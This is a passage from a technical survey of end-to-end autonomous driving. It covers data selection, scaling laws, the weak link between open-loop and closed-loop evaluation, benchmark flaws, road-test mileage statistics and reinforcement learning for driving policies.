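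value = w₁ × risk + w₂ × uncertainty + w₃ × rarity

Risk measures how close the scene came to an accident, uncertainty measures how unsure the current policy is about it, and rarity measures how much it differs from the existing training data. A scene's value changes over time, because once the policy handles construction zones well, its uncertainty about them falls and another construction zone adds little. The engineer must still set the formula's weights, which is the hard part. A scene can also score high for uncertainty or rarity just because a camera was dirty.

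Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead measured what each group of clips contributes. Their method, MOSAIC, divides the available clips into groups, for example by city, and trains on small samples from each. It then fits a curve to the improvement in the driving score from adding n clips of group i:

gainᵢ(n) = aᵢ × (1 − e^(−n/τᵢ))

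Here aᵢ is the most the group can contribute, and τᵢ determines how quickly the gain from each additional clip shrinks. MOSAIC repeatedly adds a clip from whichever group has the largest expected gain from one more. Suppose city A has a = 4 and τ = 500, and city B has a = 2 and τ = 100. The first clip from A is worth about 4/500 = 0.008 points and the first from B about 2/100 = 0.02, so MOSAIC starts with B. After about 92 clips, the next one from B is worth 0.008 points too, and MOSAIC starts adding clips from A.

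With this method, a policy trained on 42 percent fewer clips performed as well as one trained on the whole collection. The collections were small, about 13 and 90 hours, and the method assumes that the groups' contributions simply add up. It also needs a driving score that rewards good driving, because it selects whatever data raises that score.

A few thousand well-chosen clips can make a large difference. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) divided two million recorded demonstrations into 23 types of scene and picked two that their policy handled badly. They then added examples of these scenes while keeping the total amount of data the same.

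| Scene | Examples | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes to leave for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a highway from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

About 17,000 extra clips, less than 1 percent of the data, cut the error in the first scene by a third. Based on the trend in the same study, cutting the average error over all scenes by a third would take roughly eight times as much data of every kind, or 14 million more demonstrations. This comparison favors targeted collection somewhat, because scenes that the policy handles badly have more room for improvement. The errors also come from an open-loop test.

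A fleet may not have to find every combination of circumstances. Zheng and colleagues entirely removed two other types of scene from the training data, one of which involved steering around an obstacle on a highway. A policy trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse on the removed scenes than on similar scenes it had trained on. With two million demonstrations, the policy did better on the highway obstacles than on the similar scenes, apparently by combining what it had learned from driving fast and from avoiding obstacles at low speed.

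### Ten hours against a hundred

More data can also fail to help. In 2019 Codevilla and colleagues recorded more than 400 hours of a privileged teacher's driving in CARLA, filtered out simulation failures and duplicates, and kept 100 hours. The table compares CILRS's success rates after training on 10 hours and on all 100 hours.

| Test conditions | Empty streets | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
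|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% → 96% | 83% → 87% | 43% → 42% |
| New weather | 99% → 99% | 77% → 80% | 47% → 38% |
| New town | 66% → 72% | 50% → 49% | 23% → 21% |
| New town and weather | 91% → 55% | 57% → 43% | 25% → 13% |

The policy trained on 10 hours did better in eight of the 12 tests, although in four of those the difference was two points or less. The policy trained on 100 hours did better in three. It did much worse only in the new town with new weather, mostly because of the inertia problem. In regular traffic there, with 100 hours of data instead of 10, collisions with vehicles fell from 23 to 19 percent of trips and collisions with pedestrians from 7 to 2 percent, while timeouts rose from 6 to 28 percent. The drop in collisions is not necessarily a sign of better driving, because a car that stands still has fewer chances to hit anything.

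The additional 90 hours came from the same small town and added little variety. The teacher never changed lanes or overtook, so recording it for longer would not have produced an example of either. The policy also reacted better to vehicles whose model and color were common in the recordings.

### What an exponent means

Researchers describe the effect of more data with scaling laws. In the simplest form, the error E depends on the amount of data x as follows:

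E = β × x^(−c)

The constant β sets the level of the error, and the exponent c determines how quickly it falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/c) times as much data. With c = 0.4, that is a factor of about 6, and with c = 0.2 it is 32. With c = 0.1 it is 1,024, so a company with 1,000 hours of data would need about a million.

Often the error also approaches a floor that more data cannot lower. Naumann and colleagues trained a network with one front camera on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They measured how far the end of its three-second path was from the human's position, and set the error after 16 hours to 1:

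E = 0.543 + 1.358 × x^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours, the fitted curve gives an error of 0.58. Only 0.04 of that is above the floor, so even unlimited data would reduce the error by about 7 percent more. According to the curve, a 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5 percent improvement about 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because a curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192.

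Performance depends on the network as much as on the data. When Naumann and colleagues replaced the image layers with a version about twice as large, the new network needed about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one trained on 8,192. Training can also reuse recordings. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that repeated recordings were as useful as new ones for a model that generates driving video, perhaps because training adds different random noise on each pass. The result may not carry over to a driving policy that receives the same target every time.

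### Whether the gains last when the car drives

All these exponents describe open-loop errors. Three of the studies also let their policies drive in simulation:

| Study | Most training data | Open-loop error | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Over 30,000 hours | Exponent of 0.188 | Safety improves quickly, then more slowly from 200,000 to 700,000 of 4 million demonstrations |
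| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Exponent of 0.396, with a floor | No improvement after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Falls steadily with computation, with a floor | Failures fall in a similar way |

In their simulator, which reconstructed 100 recorded scenes, Zheng and colleagues found that the scores for following the route and making progress rose steadily with more data. The score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly, which they attribute to causal confusion and to the lack of any training loss for the rules. The open-loop and closed-loop tests used different scenes, so their results are not exactly comparable.

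The result from Naumann and colleagues is harder to dismiss because the task was easy. The car had to stay on a highway with hardly any traffic, yet it left the road about once per kilometer, and training on more than 256 hours of driving did not lower that rate. Making the training images look more like the simulator's did not help, nor did a larger planning stage. Naumann and colleagues partly blame distribution shift and suggest adding examples of recovery, as DAgger does. PilotNet, from the same group at NVIDIA, was trained on shifted and rotated images and drove much further between interventions on real highways. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the gap is consistent with distribution shift.

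Baniodeh and colleagues did find closed-loop gains, with a network that receives the positions of road users instead of camera images. They trained 84 versions with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters, using different amounts of computation C, and found that the best number of parameters N and of training examples D grow as:

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computation, the best network was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same computation, which makes them easier to run on a car's computer. Baniodeh and colleagues then briefly trained the networks to follow a route and let them drive for 30 seconds at a time among simulated cars, some of which could react. The number of failures fell as computation increased.

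Several things may explain the difference from the other two studies. Baniodeh and colleagues increased the size of the network together with the data, so their curve does not show the effect of data alone. Their policy generated 128 trajectories at every step and chose one close to the others, with an adjustment for progress, which should suppress occasional bad plans. They also counted a drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human had. The two distance conditions measure similarity to the human driver, which the network was trained to achieve. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a law for closed-loop driving.

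In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what a policy learns as its training data grows. They trained policies by behavior cloning on up to about 90,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Closed-loop driving improved but began to level off at about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. They also trained simple classifiers to read the future positions of other vehicles from the network's internal activations. With more data, the policies got better at ignoring irrelevant distant vehicles, but no better at picking out the vehicles that mattered. In near-collisions, information about where the dangerous vehicle was going appeared in the network too late. Removing other vehicles at random should have made driving easier, but the policies drove worse. The scenes were mostly ordinary driving, in which a policy can do well without predicting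 what a dangerous vehicle will do.

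## Testing a learned driver before it goes on the road

In Naumann and colleagues' experiments, the policy's plans kept getting closer to human driving in the open-loop test long after its driving in simulation had stopped improving, so a team that ran only the open-loop test would have reported steady progress.

### How weakly open-loop error predicts driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how closely the two kinds of test agree. They trained 45 networks in CARLA, varying the amount of data, the number of layers, the loss and other settings. At several points in training, they compared each network's steering with recorded driving and also had it attempt 25 trips in traffic. They then calculated the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 1 means the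 two quantities fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

In a new town with new weather, the correlation was 0.39 among the half of the results with the lowest error, so the error accounted for about 15 percent (0.39 squared) of the variation in success. Three of the networks had almost the same squared error in the new town, between 0.0065 and 0.0066, but completed 4, 36 and 56 percent of their trips.

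Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar average errors on recorded driving. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. The crashing network's steering was far off for only a short time during a turn, which hardly changed its average error over a whole recording.

The test became more informative when the recordings showed the road from off-course positions, as we would expect from distribution shift. Recordings with steering noise raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding images from two side cameras raised it to 0.77.

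Changing the error measure also helped, even with ordinary recordings. The correlation was 0.61 for the absolute error and 0.65 when the team only checked whether the network and the driver both chose left, straight or right. Weighting errors by speed or summing them over several steps did not raise the correlation further, although both should better reflect how far a car drifts. All these correlations come from one simulator. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) observes that researchers have rarely studied the question outside simple settings.

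### Planning on nuScenes without cameras

Despite these findings, nuScenes became the usual test for end-to-end planners such as UniAD and VAD. Researchers ranked them mainly by the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds, along with the collision rate.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested a small network that had no camera or lidar input. It received 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its planned path was on average 0.29 meters from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 meters for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD. VAD had a slightly lower collision rate, 0.14 percent compared with 0.19, a difference of two or three of the 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues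 called their network an impractical toy that could not drive on a real road.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the same scoring code for every planner. It also removed the past positions from the camera-free network's input, because a human driver had produced them.

| Planner | Distance from the human's path | Collisions | Path crosses the road edge |
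|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, with the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, with the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Own motion and command, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

UniAD and VAD came close to the camera-free network's performance only when they also received the car's own motion. When Li and colleagues gave this version of VAD blank images, it no longer detected anything, but its average distance from the human's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. Halving the speed value in its input raised the distance to 3.19 meters. VAD was therefore planning mostly by continuing the car's motion, which is the copycat problem, and it scored well on the test by doing so.

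Almost three quarters of the nuScenes dataset is straight driving, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. The driving command given to the model also revealed part of the human's path, because the usual scoring set it to "left" or "right" if the human ended up more than two meters to that side within the next three seconds. The collision check divided the ground into half-meter squares, which were so coarse that about 2 percent of the human drivers' own paths registered as collisions.

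The new road-edge measure showed a danger that the older scores had missed. UniAD's final optimization, which moves the path away from other road users, lowered its collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 percent but raised the share of paths that crossed the road edge from 1.72 to 7.83 percent.

### A planner that wins one test and loses the other

In the nuScenes case, a network that could not drive scored well. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) shows that a planner that can drive can also score badly. The paper uses nuPlan, a dataset of 1,300 hours of real driving with a simulator that runs 15-second scenes. Planners receive a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images.

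One of their planners was the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for following traffic that is more than 20 years old. It keeps to the center of a lane and calculates its acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the car ahead:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s\* / s)²)

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ is the target speed, s\* is the desired gap, and δ sets how gradually the car approaches its target speed. On an empty road, the car stops accelerating when v reaches v₀. Behind another car, it starts to brake before the gap shrinks to s\*.

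Dauner and colleagues extended this rule into a planner called PDM-Closed, which applies it with five target speeds and three sideways positions to produce 15 candidate trajectories. The planner assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction, simulates each candidate for four seconds, and follows the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. The table shows scores out of 100.

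| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned, lane center and own motion only) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of the planners that did not combine rules and learning, although it received no information about other road users. When it controlled the car, its errors built up, and in one example it left the road within seconds. In the same scene, the Intelligent Driver Model drove safely, but its open-loop score fell because it chose a different lane from the human driver.

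The 2023 nuPlan competition counted both open-loop and closed-loop scores, so Dauner and colleagues combined the two approaches in PDM-Hybrid. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan. PDM-Hybrid keeps PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and uses a small network to adjust the rest to resemble human driving. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84, even though the car never follows the adjusted part of the plan. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the competition.

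These results are better evidence against the open-loop test than for rule-based driving, because PDM-Closed had perfect information about its surroundings and its scoring function closely resembled the one used in the closed-loop test.

### Scoring a plan by its consequences

*NAVSIM* (2024) turned PDM-Closed's scoring function into a test for camera-based policies. The policy receives real sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A program then simulates a car following that plan while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The score is:

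score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1. A plan that is safe and comfortable but makes only 80 percent of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.92. The score drops to zero if the car leaves the road or is at fault in a collision with another road user. A safe plan that differs from the human's can still score well.

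The benchmark also excludes easy scenes, where a planner that just kept its speed and direction scored above 80 percent, and scenes where the human driver scored below 80 percent. This filtering lowered the simple planner's score from 79 to 22 percent and raised the human drivers' score from 91 to 95 percent.

In NAVSIM, the policy plans only once and never faces the results of its own mistakes. *BLUE* (2026), which uses NAVSIM to test a language-based driving model, notes that the benchmark does not model accumulating errors or longer interactions with traffic.

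NAVSIM v2 adds penalties for running red lights and driving the wrong way, but doesn't penalize a violation that the human driver also committed. It also tests recovery by restarting the policy from positions near the recorded path. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report that a recent version of TransFuser on the public leaderboard has a no-collision score of 96.6 from the original positions and 79.9 from the altered ones. The policy still plans only once from each position.

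*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists top scores of 93.5 on the original NAVSIM and 90.1 on NAVSIM v2. The first score is close to the human score, which leaves little room to distinguish better planners. The version with selected hard scenes is far more demanding. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored 38.0 on it, the best result in their comparison, though they say that models with larger image networks score higher.

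Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, concentrates on rare situations. Human raters grade several possible paths for each test scene, and a policy scores well if its plan is close to a highly rated path. This allows for more than one good path, but the test is still open-loop.

### Letting the policy drive

Bench2Drive runs in the CARLA simulator, which renders new images after every action and lets other road users react. Each short route contains one difficult situation. TFv6 had the highest score, 94.7, in Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' October 2026 comparison, and it completed 82 percent of the routes without any infraction. Because the images are computer graphics, a high score doesn't show that a policy can interpret a real street.

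The test's own software can also do some of the driving. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes ignores the policy's steering and aims at the next target point on the route. In some situations it did so in more than half of all frames. They ran UniAD and VAD on ten routes with and without this feature:

| Planner | Standard controller | Policy always steers | Policy always steers, target points as in training |
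|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |

A third program, which used no sensors and drove toward the target points at a constant 5 meters per second, scored 48.6 with the standard controller. The two well-known networks did only slightly better, so UniAD's published scores on the full benchmark probably overstate how well it drives. The last column also corrects for a mismatch in the distance to the target points, which was typically about five meters in the training data but roughly ten times that in the test.

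Bench2Drive's comfort score has a different flaw. It divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts how many are smooth, so every second that a stuck car stands still counts as smooth. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured comfort by distance instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

HUGSIM, like AlpaSim, uses 3D reconstructions of recorded streets instead of artificial towns. The images become less reliable as the car moves further from the original camera positions. HUGSIM scores policies as NAVSIM does, by the trajectories they plan instead of the path the car takes. The best HUGSIM score that Rowe and colleagues reported in June 2026 was 38.5 out of 100, by a policy that completed only half of each route on average. That policy scored 67.4 on easy scenes and 19.1 on hard ones.

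AlpaSim results are hard to rank. Gao and colleagues reported 0.907 out of a maximum of 1, while NVIDIA reported 1.50 for Alpamayo 2 Super, so they must have used different scoring rules. The other cars in Gao and colleagues' scenes also replayed their recorded movements. If the policy brakes earlier than the human did, a replayed car behind it may hit it, even though a real driver would have slowed down. For this reason, Waymo considers replayed traffic insufficient and uses simulated traffic that reacts.

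Simulating traffic that reacts introduces its own errors, because it requires a model of how people respond. In Dauner and colleagues' tests, the human drivers' own recorded trajectories scored 94 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements, but 80 when those cars reacted. The simulated drivers behaved differently from the real people the human drivers had been responding to.

### Whether the newer scores predict driving

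Wang and colleagues checked how well published open-loop results predict driving scores on Bench2Drive, using rank correlation, which measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the planners. For seven planners, the distance from the human's path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the driving score. Perfect agreement would be −1, because a smaller distance is better. UniAD had the smallest distance of the seven but the second-lowest driving score.

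NAVSIM did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for eight planners. Its progress term alone reached 0.83. Its collision term reached only 0.45, partly because almost all the planners had high collision scores. The two rankings differed most clearly on SafeDrive, a cautious planner that came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to time limits and penalties for driving too slowly.

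This is encouraging for NAVSIM, but eight planners is a small sample, and the scores came from several papers. Developers also generally train a separate network for each benchmark, so the comparison shows that good designs tend to do well on both benchmarks, not that a particular trained network with a high NAVSIM score will drive well. KE:SAI avoids this problem by running one policy with the same weights on six benchmarks.

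### A network that exploited its simulator

Closed-loop tests can also mislead, as NVIDIA's PilotNet team discovered in 2019. Bojarski and colleagues tested their networks in a simulator built from recorded video. At each step, the simulator took the frame nearest to the simulated car and transformed it to show the view from the car's position. A network failed the test if a wheel touched the edge of the lane. For years, networks that did better in this simulator also did better on the road.

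As the team then added training data and changed the network, the average distance between failures in the simulator kept rising, but the real car became less stable. The team found a clue when it accidentally included some recordings of lane changes in the simulator tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly, at exactly the point where the human driver had done so.

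The cause was the image transformation, which assumes flat ground and so distorts poles and other upright objects. The distortion grows with distance from the original camera. In training, the correct path always led back to the human driver's path, where the distortion disappears, so a network could learn to steer toward the least distorted view instead of following the road. The simulator used the same transformation, so this strategy worked there too, but it failed on the road, where camera images have no such distortions.

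Each time the team kept the design with the best simulator score, they unintentionally favored networks that relied more heavily on the distortions. Some networks did this even in artificial images of perfectly flat ground, apparently by using differences between pixels too subtle for people to see.

To measure the problem, the team drove the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge of a lane and once near the right edge. They then ran the network in a simulation built from each recording. A network that follows the road should drive in the same part of the lane both times, while one that follows the distortions will move toward wherever the human drove. The team calculated a score from the difference:

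score = ½ × |(y_L − ȳ) / h_L + (y_R − ȳ) / h_R| × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane center in the left and right simulations, and ȳ is the average of the two. The human's distances are h_L and h_R. Distances are positive to the left of center and negative to the right.

Suppose the human drove one meter left of center and then one meter right, and the network drove 0.5 meters left and then 0.5 meters right. Then ȳ is 0, and the score is ½ × (0.5/1 + 0.5/1) × 100%, or 50 percent. A network that copies the human's position exactly scores 100 percent. One that drives 0.3 meters left of center in both simulations scores zero, because subtracting ȳ removes any constant tendency to one side. A low score therefore shows that the network isn't using the distortions, but the network may still drive badly.

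Networks trained on the human's path and selected for their simulator results often scored above 50 percent. The team fixed this by training networks to follow the lane center instead. Because the recorded cars were often slightly off-center, the least distorted view no longer indicated where to drive. Scores fell below 5 percent, and the new networks drove very well on the road.

The same thing could happen whenever a team trains and tests a policy on the same reconstructed images. Testing it in a second simulator that makes its images differently would give some protection, but the PilotNet team discovered the problem only because they also drove the real car.

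### How many miles are enough

Road tests avoid these flaws, but serious failures are so rare that the tests take a very long time. Suppose a car fails with probability p in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance that it completes n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n miles without a failure, one can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about:

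3 / n

DAVE-2 drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway without an intervention, which puts the upper bound on its intervention rate at 0.3 per mile. A network that needs help about every three miles could therefore have made the same drive.

In the United States, about 1.2 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to NHTSA, and the rate has fallen somewhat since. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car's rate is below 1.2, a company would need to drive 250 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate per mile). Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August 2026. Even if no one had died in any crash involving its cars, 200 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

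A car with a true fatality rate half that of 2024 could easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and the chance of having none would be only about 22 percent. After one death, the miles already driven would still count, but the total needed would rise to about 400 million.

Injuries and minor crashes happen far more often than deaths, so a company can compare those rates much sooner. The calculation also assumes that the driver, the roads and the weather stay the same. A thousand test cars each covering 100,000 miles a year would need two and a half years to drive 250 million miles, and the company would probably replace the network more than once in that time.

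## Improving an imitating driver with reinforcement learning

Suppose a human driver passes a parked car with 0.6 meters to spare. One policy plans a path 0.7 meters farther from the car, and another plans a path 0.7 meters closer. An imitation loss measures only the distance from the human's path, so both plans have the same squared error, 0.49, even though the second one hits the car. ChauffeurNet added a penalty for planned collisions, but a penalty on a single plan doesn't cover the plan's consequences several seconds later.

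Reinforcement learning scores what happens when the policy drives, so it can penalize crashes directly. But it needs a simulator in which the policy can make mistakes safely. The simulator has to produce the new camera view after each action and, ideally, the reactions of other drivers. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, which someone has to write. Combining it with imitation learning makes the reward easier to write, because the recordings already contain most of what good driving involves.

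### Adding a safety reward to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two methods at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their network received the positions of other vehicles, a map, the traffic lights and the route instead of camera images. Training maximizes the sum of two averages:

average over the policy's own drives of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + λ × average over the recordings of log π(a | s)

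The first part is the total reward R, with γ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count less. The second part, behavior cloning, rises when the policy π gives a higher probability to the action a that the human took in situation s, and λ sets its weight. Both parts guide the policy in familiar situations, but the policy depends mainly on the reward when the car strays into situations that no human recorded.

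The reward covers only safety:

R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(e − 1, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, which is negative if the car has left the road. The clip function keeps the second term between −2 and 0. Driving 0.4 meters from another car lowers the reward by 0.6 points, and being half a meter off the road lowers it by 1.5. A simpler reward, which subtracted one point for an actual collision or road departure, led to more failures. The graded version also penalizes near misses, so the policy receives a negative signal before it crashes.

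Lu and colleagues also sorted the recordings by difficulty. They trained a classifier on about 86,000 labeled examples to predict whether a planner would crash or nearly crash in the same scene. Training on the hardest 10 percent of scenes instead of all of them lowered behavior cloning's failure rate on the hardest 1 percent from 9.7 to 5.8 percent, without any reward. A failure is a collision or road departure within a ten-second scene. The table compares four methods trained on the hardest 10 percent.

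| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in a simulator and learns to make whole drives resemble human ones. On the hardest scenes, combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to 38 percent fewer failures than closed-loop imitation and 55 percent fewer than behavior cloning, but closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often across all scenes. The combined policy also covered less distance, which may account for some of its safety. In a separate experiment, a small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance with little effect on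 safety, while a large one made the driving worse.

The other road users replayed their recorded movements. Of 40 sampled failures by the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which another road user hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been, compared with six of 40 for closed-loop imitation. Real drivers might have braked in some of these cases, so the test may understate the combined policy's advantage.

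### How the weights change the driving

A reward with several terms depends on how its author weighs them. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. In the next ten seconds it can stay where it is, push into a small gap at once, or turn into a larger gap a few seconds later. The reward is:

reward = progress in meters − C × collision − k × discomfort

The collision term is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, and discomfort measures harsh acceleration and braking. These invented values describe the three choices:

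| Choice | Progress | Chance of a collision | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 m | 0 | 0 |
| Large gap | 40 m | 0.1% | 1 |
| Small gap | 60 m | 2% | 4 |

With C = 1,000 and k = 5, the large gap has an average reward of 40 − 1 − 5 = 34, and the small gap has 60 − 20 − 20 = 20. The policy learns to take the large gap. Other weights lead to other behavior:

| C | k | Stay | Large gap | Small gap | What the car learns |
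|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 34 | 20 | Take the large gap |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 34.9 | 38 | Push in |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0 | −15 | −960 | Never turn |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 40 | Push in |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | −11 | −160 | Never turn |

The comfort term in the reward matters as much as the collision term. Without the comfort term, the car forces its way into traffic even though the penalty for a crash is the same.

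An imitation term makes the result less sensitive to these weights. One common version subtracts λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities are from those of a policy trained on human driving. The best policy then chooses each option with a probability proportional to:

p_human × e^(reward / λ)

Suppose that in this situation 30 percent of human drivers stay, 69 percent take the large gap and 1 percent push in, and let λ = 10. With C = 100, the policy takes the large gap 97 percent of the time and pushes in only 2 percent of the time. With C = 50,000, it turns into the large gap in 34 percent of the ten-second periods, so it no longer waits forever. The term also preserves human drivers' bad habits. If 30 percent of the recorded drivers had pushed in and 40 percent had taken the large gap, the policy with C = 100 would push in about half the time.

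Engineers still find the reward weights largely by trial and error. NVIDIA's guide *How to Post-Train Autonomous Vehicle Models in Closed-Loop with NVIDIA Alpamayo* suggests starting with weights of 1 for progress, −10 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road and −0.01 for distance from the recorded path. Developers then watch videos of the simulated drives and add terms for the failures they see.

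### Reinforcement learning in reconstructed streets

An untrained policy crashes almost immediately, so its drives contain little information about good driving. Most recent systems therefore learn by imitation first and add reinforcement learning afterward. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a camera-based policy this way. The policy first learned to detect lanes and road users, then to imitate human drivers, using 2,000 hours of recordings. For reinforcement learning, the team chose 4,305 short recordings of dense traffic with a high risk of collision, reconstructed each in 3D, and used 3,968 of the scenes for training and 337 for testing.

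The reward consists of penalties for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human's path, and pointing too far away from the path's direction. Any of these events ends the drive, because the reconstructed images usually become unreliable afterward.

The algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second output of the network estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. If an action turns out better than expected, its advantage A is positive, and training makes the action more likely. PPO maximizes the average of:

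min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. If ε is 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20 percent brings no further gain. This keeps one batch of drives from changing the policy too much.

During this stage, the program alternated between reinforcement learning and further imitation of human recordings. The table shows how the proportions affected the result.

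| Training in the last stage | Scenes with a collision | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.238 m |
| 2 reinforcement steps per imitation step | 13.7% | 0.274 m |
| 4 reinforcement steps per imitation step | 8.9% | 0.257 m |
| 8 reinforcement steps per imitation step | 12.5% | 0.323 m |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 0.345 m |

The policy trained with the best mixture had 61 percent fewer collisions than the same policy trained only by imitation, a drop from about 77 collisions to 30 in the 337 test scenes. The paper's headline figure, a collision rate three times lower, comes from a comparison with other systems.

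This gain required both PPO and extra training terms designed by engineers. A collision penalty arrives late and doesn't indicate what the car should have done, so the added terms specify how to correct each kind of mistake. If the car hits something ahead, they make slower actions more likely, and if something hits it from behind, they make faster ones more likely. The collision rate was 24.9 percent with PPO but without the added terms, slightly worse than with imitation alone, and 18.7 percent with the terms but without PPO.

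Other road users in *RAD* replay their recorded movements, so the policy cannot learn how people respond to it. Its comparison with imitation also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward and how much from practicing in the simulator. With RoaD, Garcia-Cobo and colleagues more than halved collisions through practice without any reward, although in a different test.

### A hundred million steps in CARLA

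Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, applied PPO on a larger scale at Qualcomm. They began with a vision-language-action model of about one billion parameters and trained it to imitate an expert on 3.1 million samples from CARLA. They then froze the model and trained a small additional network to correct its plans. The new network shifts the path sideways at four points ahead of the car and adjusts the target speed, both within fixed limits. This stage uses no imitation loss, but starting from the frozen model's plan restrains the new network in a similar way. The final driving score was 39.9 with this design and 33.9 when the new network controlled the steering and pedals directly.

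The reward at each step is:

reward = route progress × soft penalties − hard penalty

Each soft penalty multiplies the reward for a step's progress by a factor between 0 and 1. A hard penalty, such as one for a collision or running a red light, also ends the drive. The team ran 64 copies of CARLA on 32 older graphics processors and kept the driving model on eight newer ones. Collecting 100 million samples took about six days.

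Reinforcement learning raised the imitation policy's driving score from 18.4 to 39.9 on the long routes of CARLA's Longest6 v2 benchmark, and the share of routes completed successfully rose from zero to a quarter. The gain depended on the scale of training. After 10 million samples, with smaller training batches, the score was only 12.7, lower than before reinforcement learning began. After 40 million it was 25.3.

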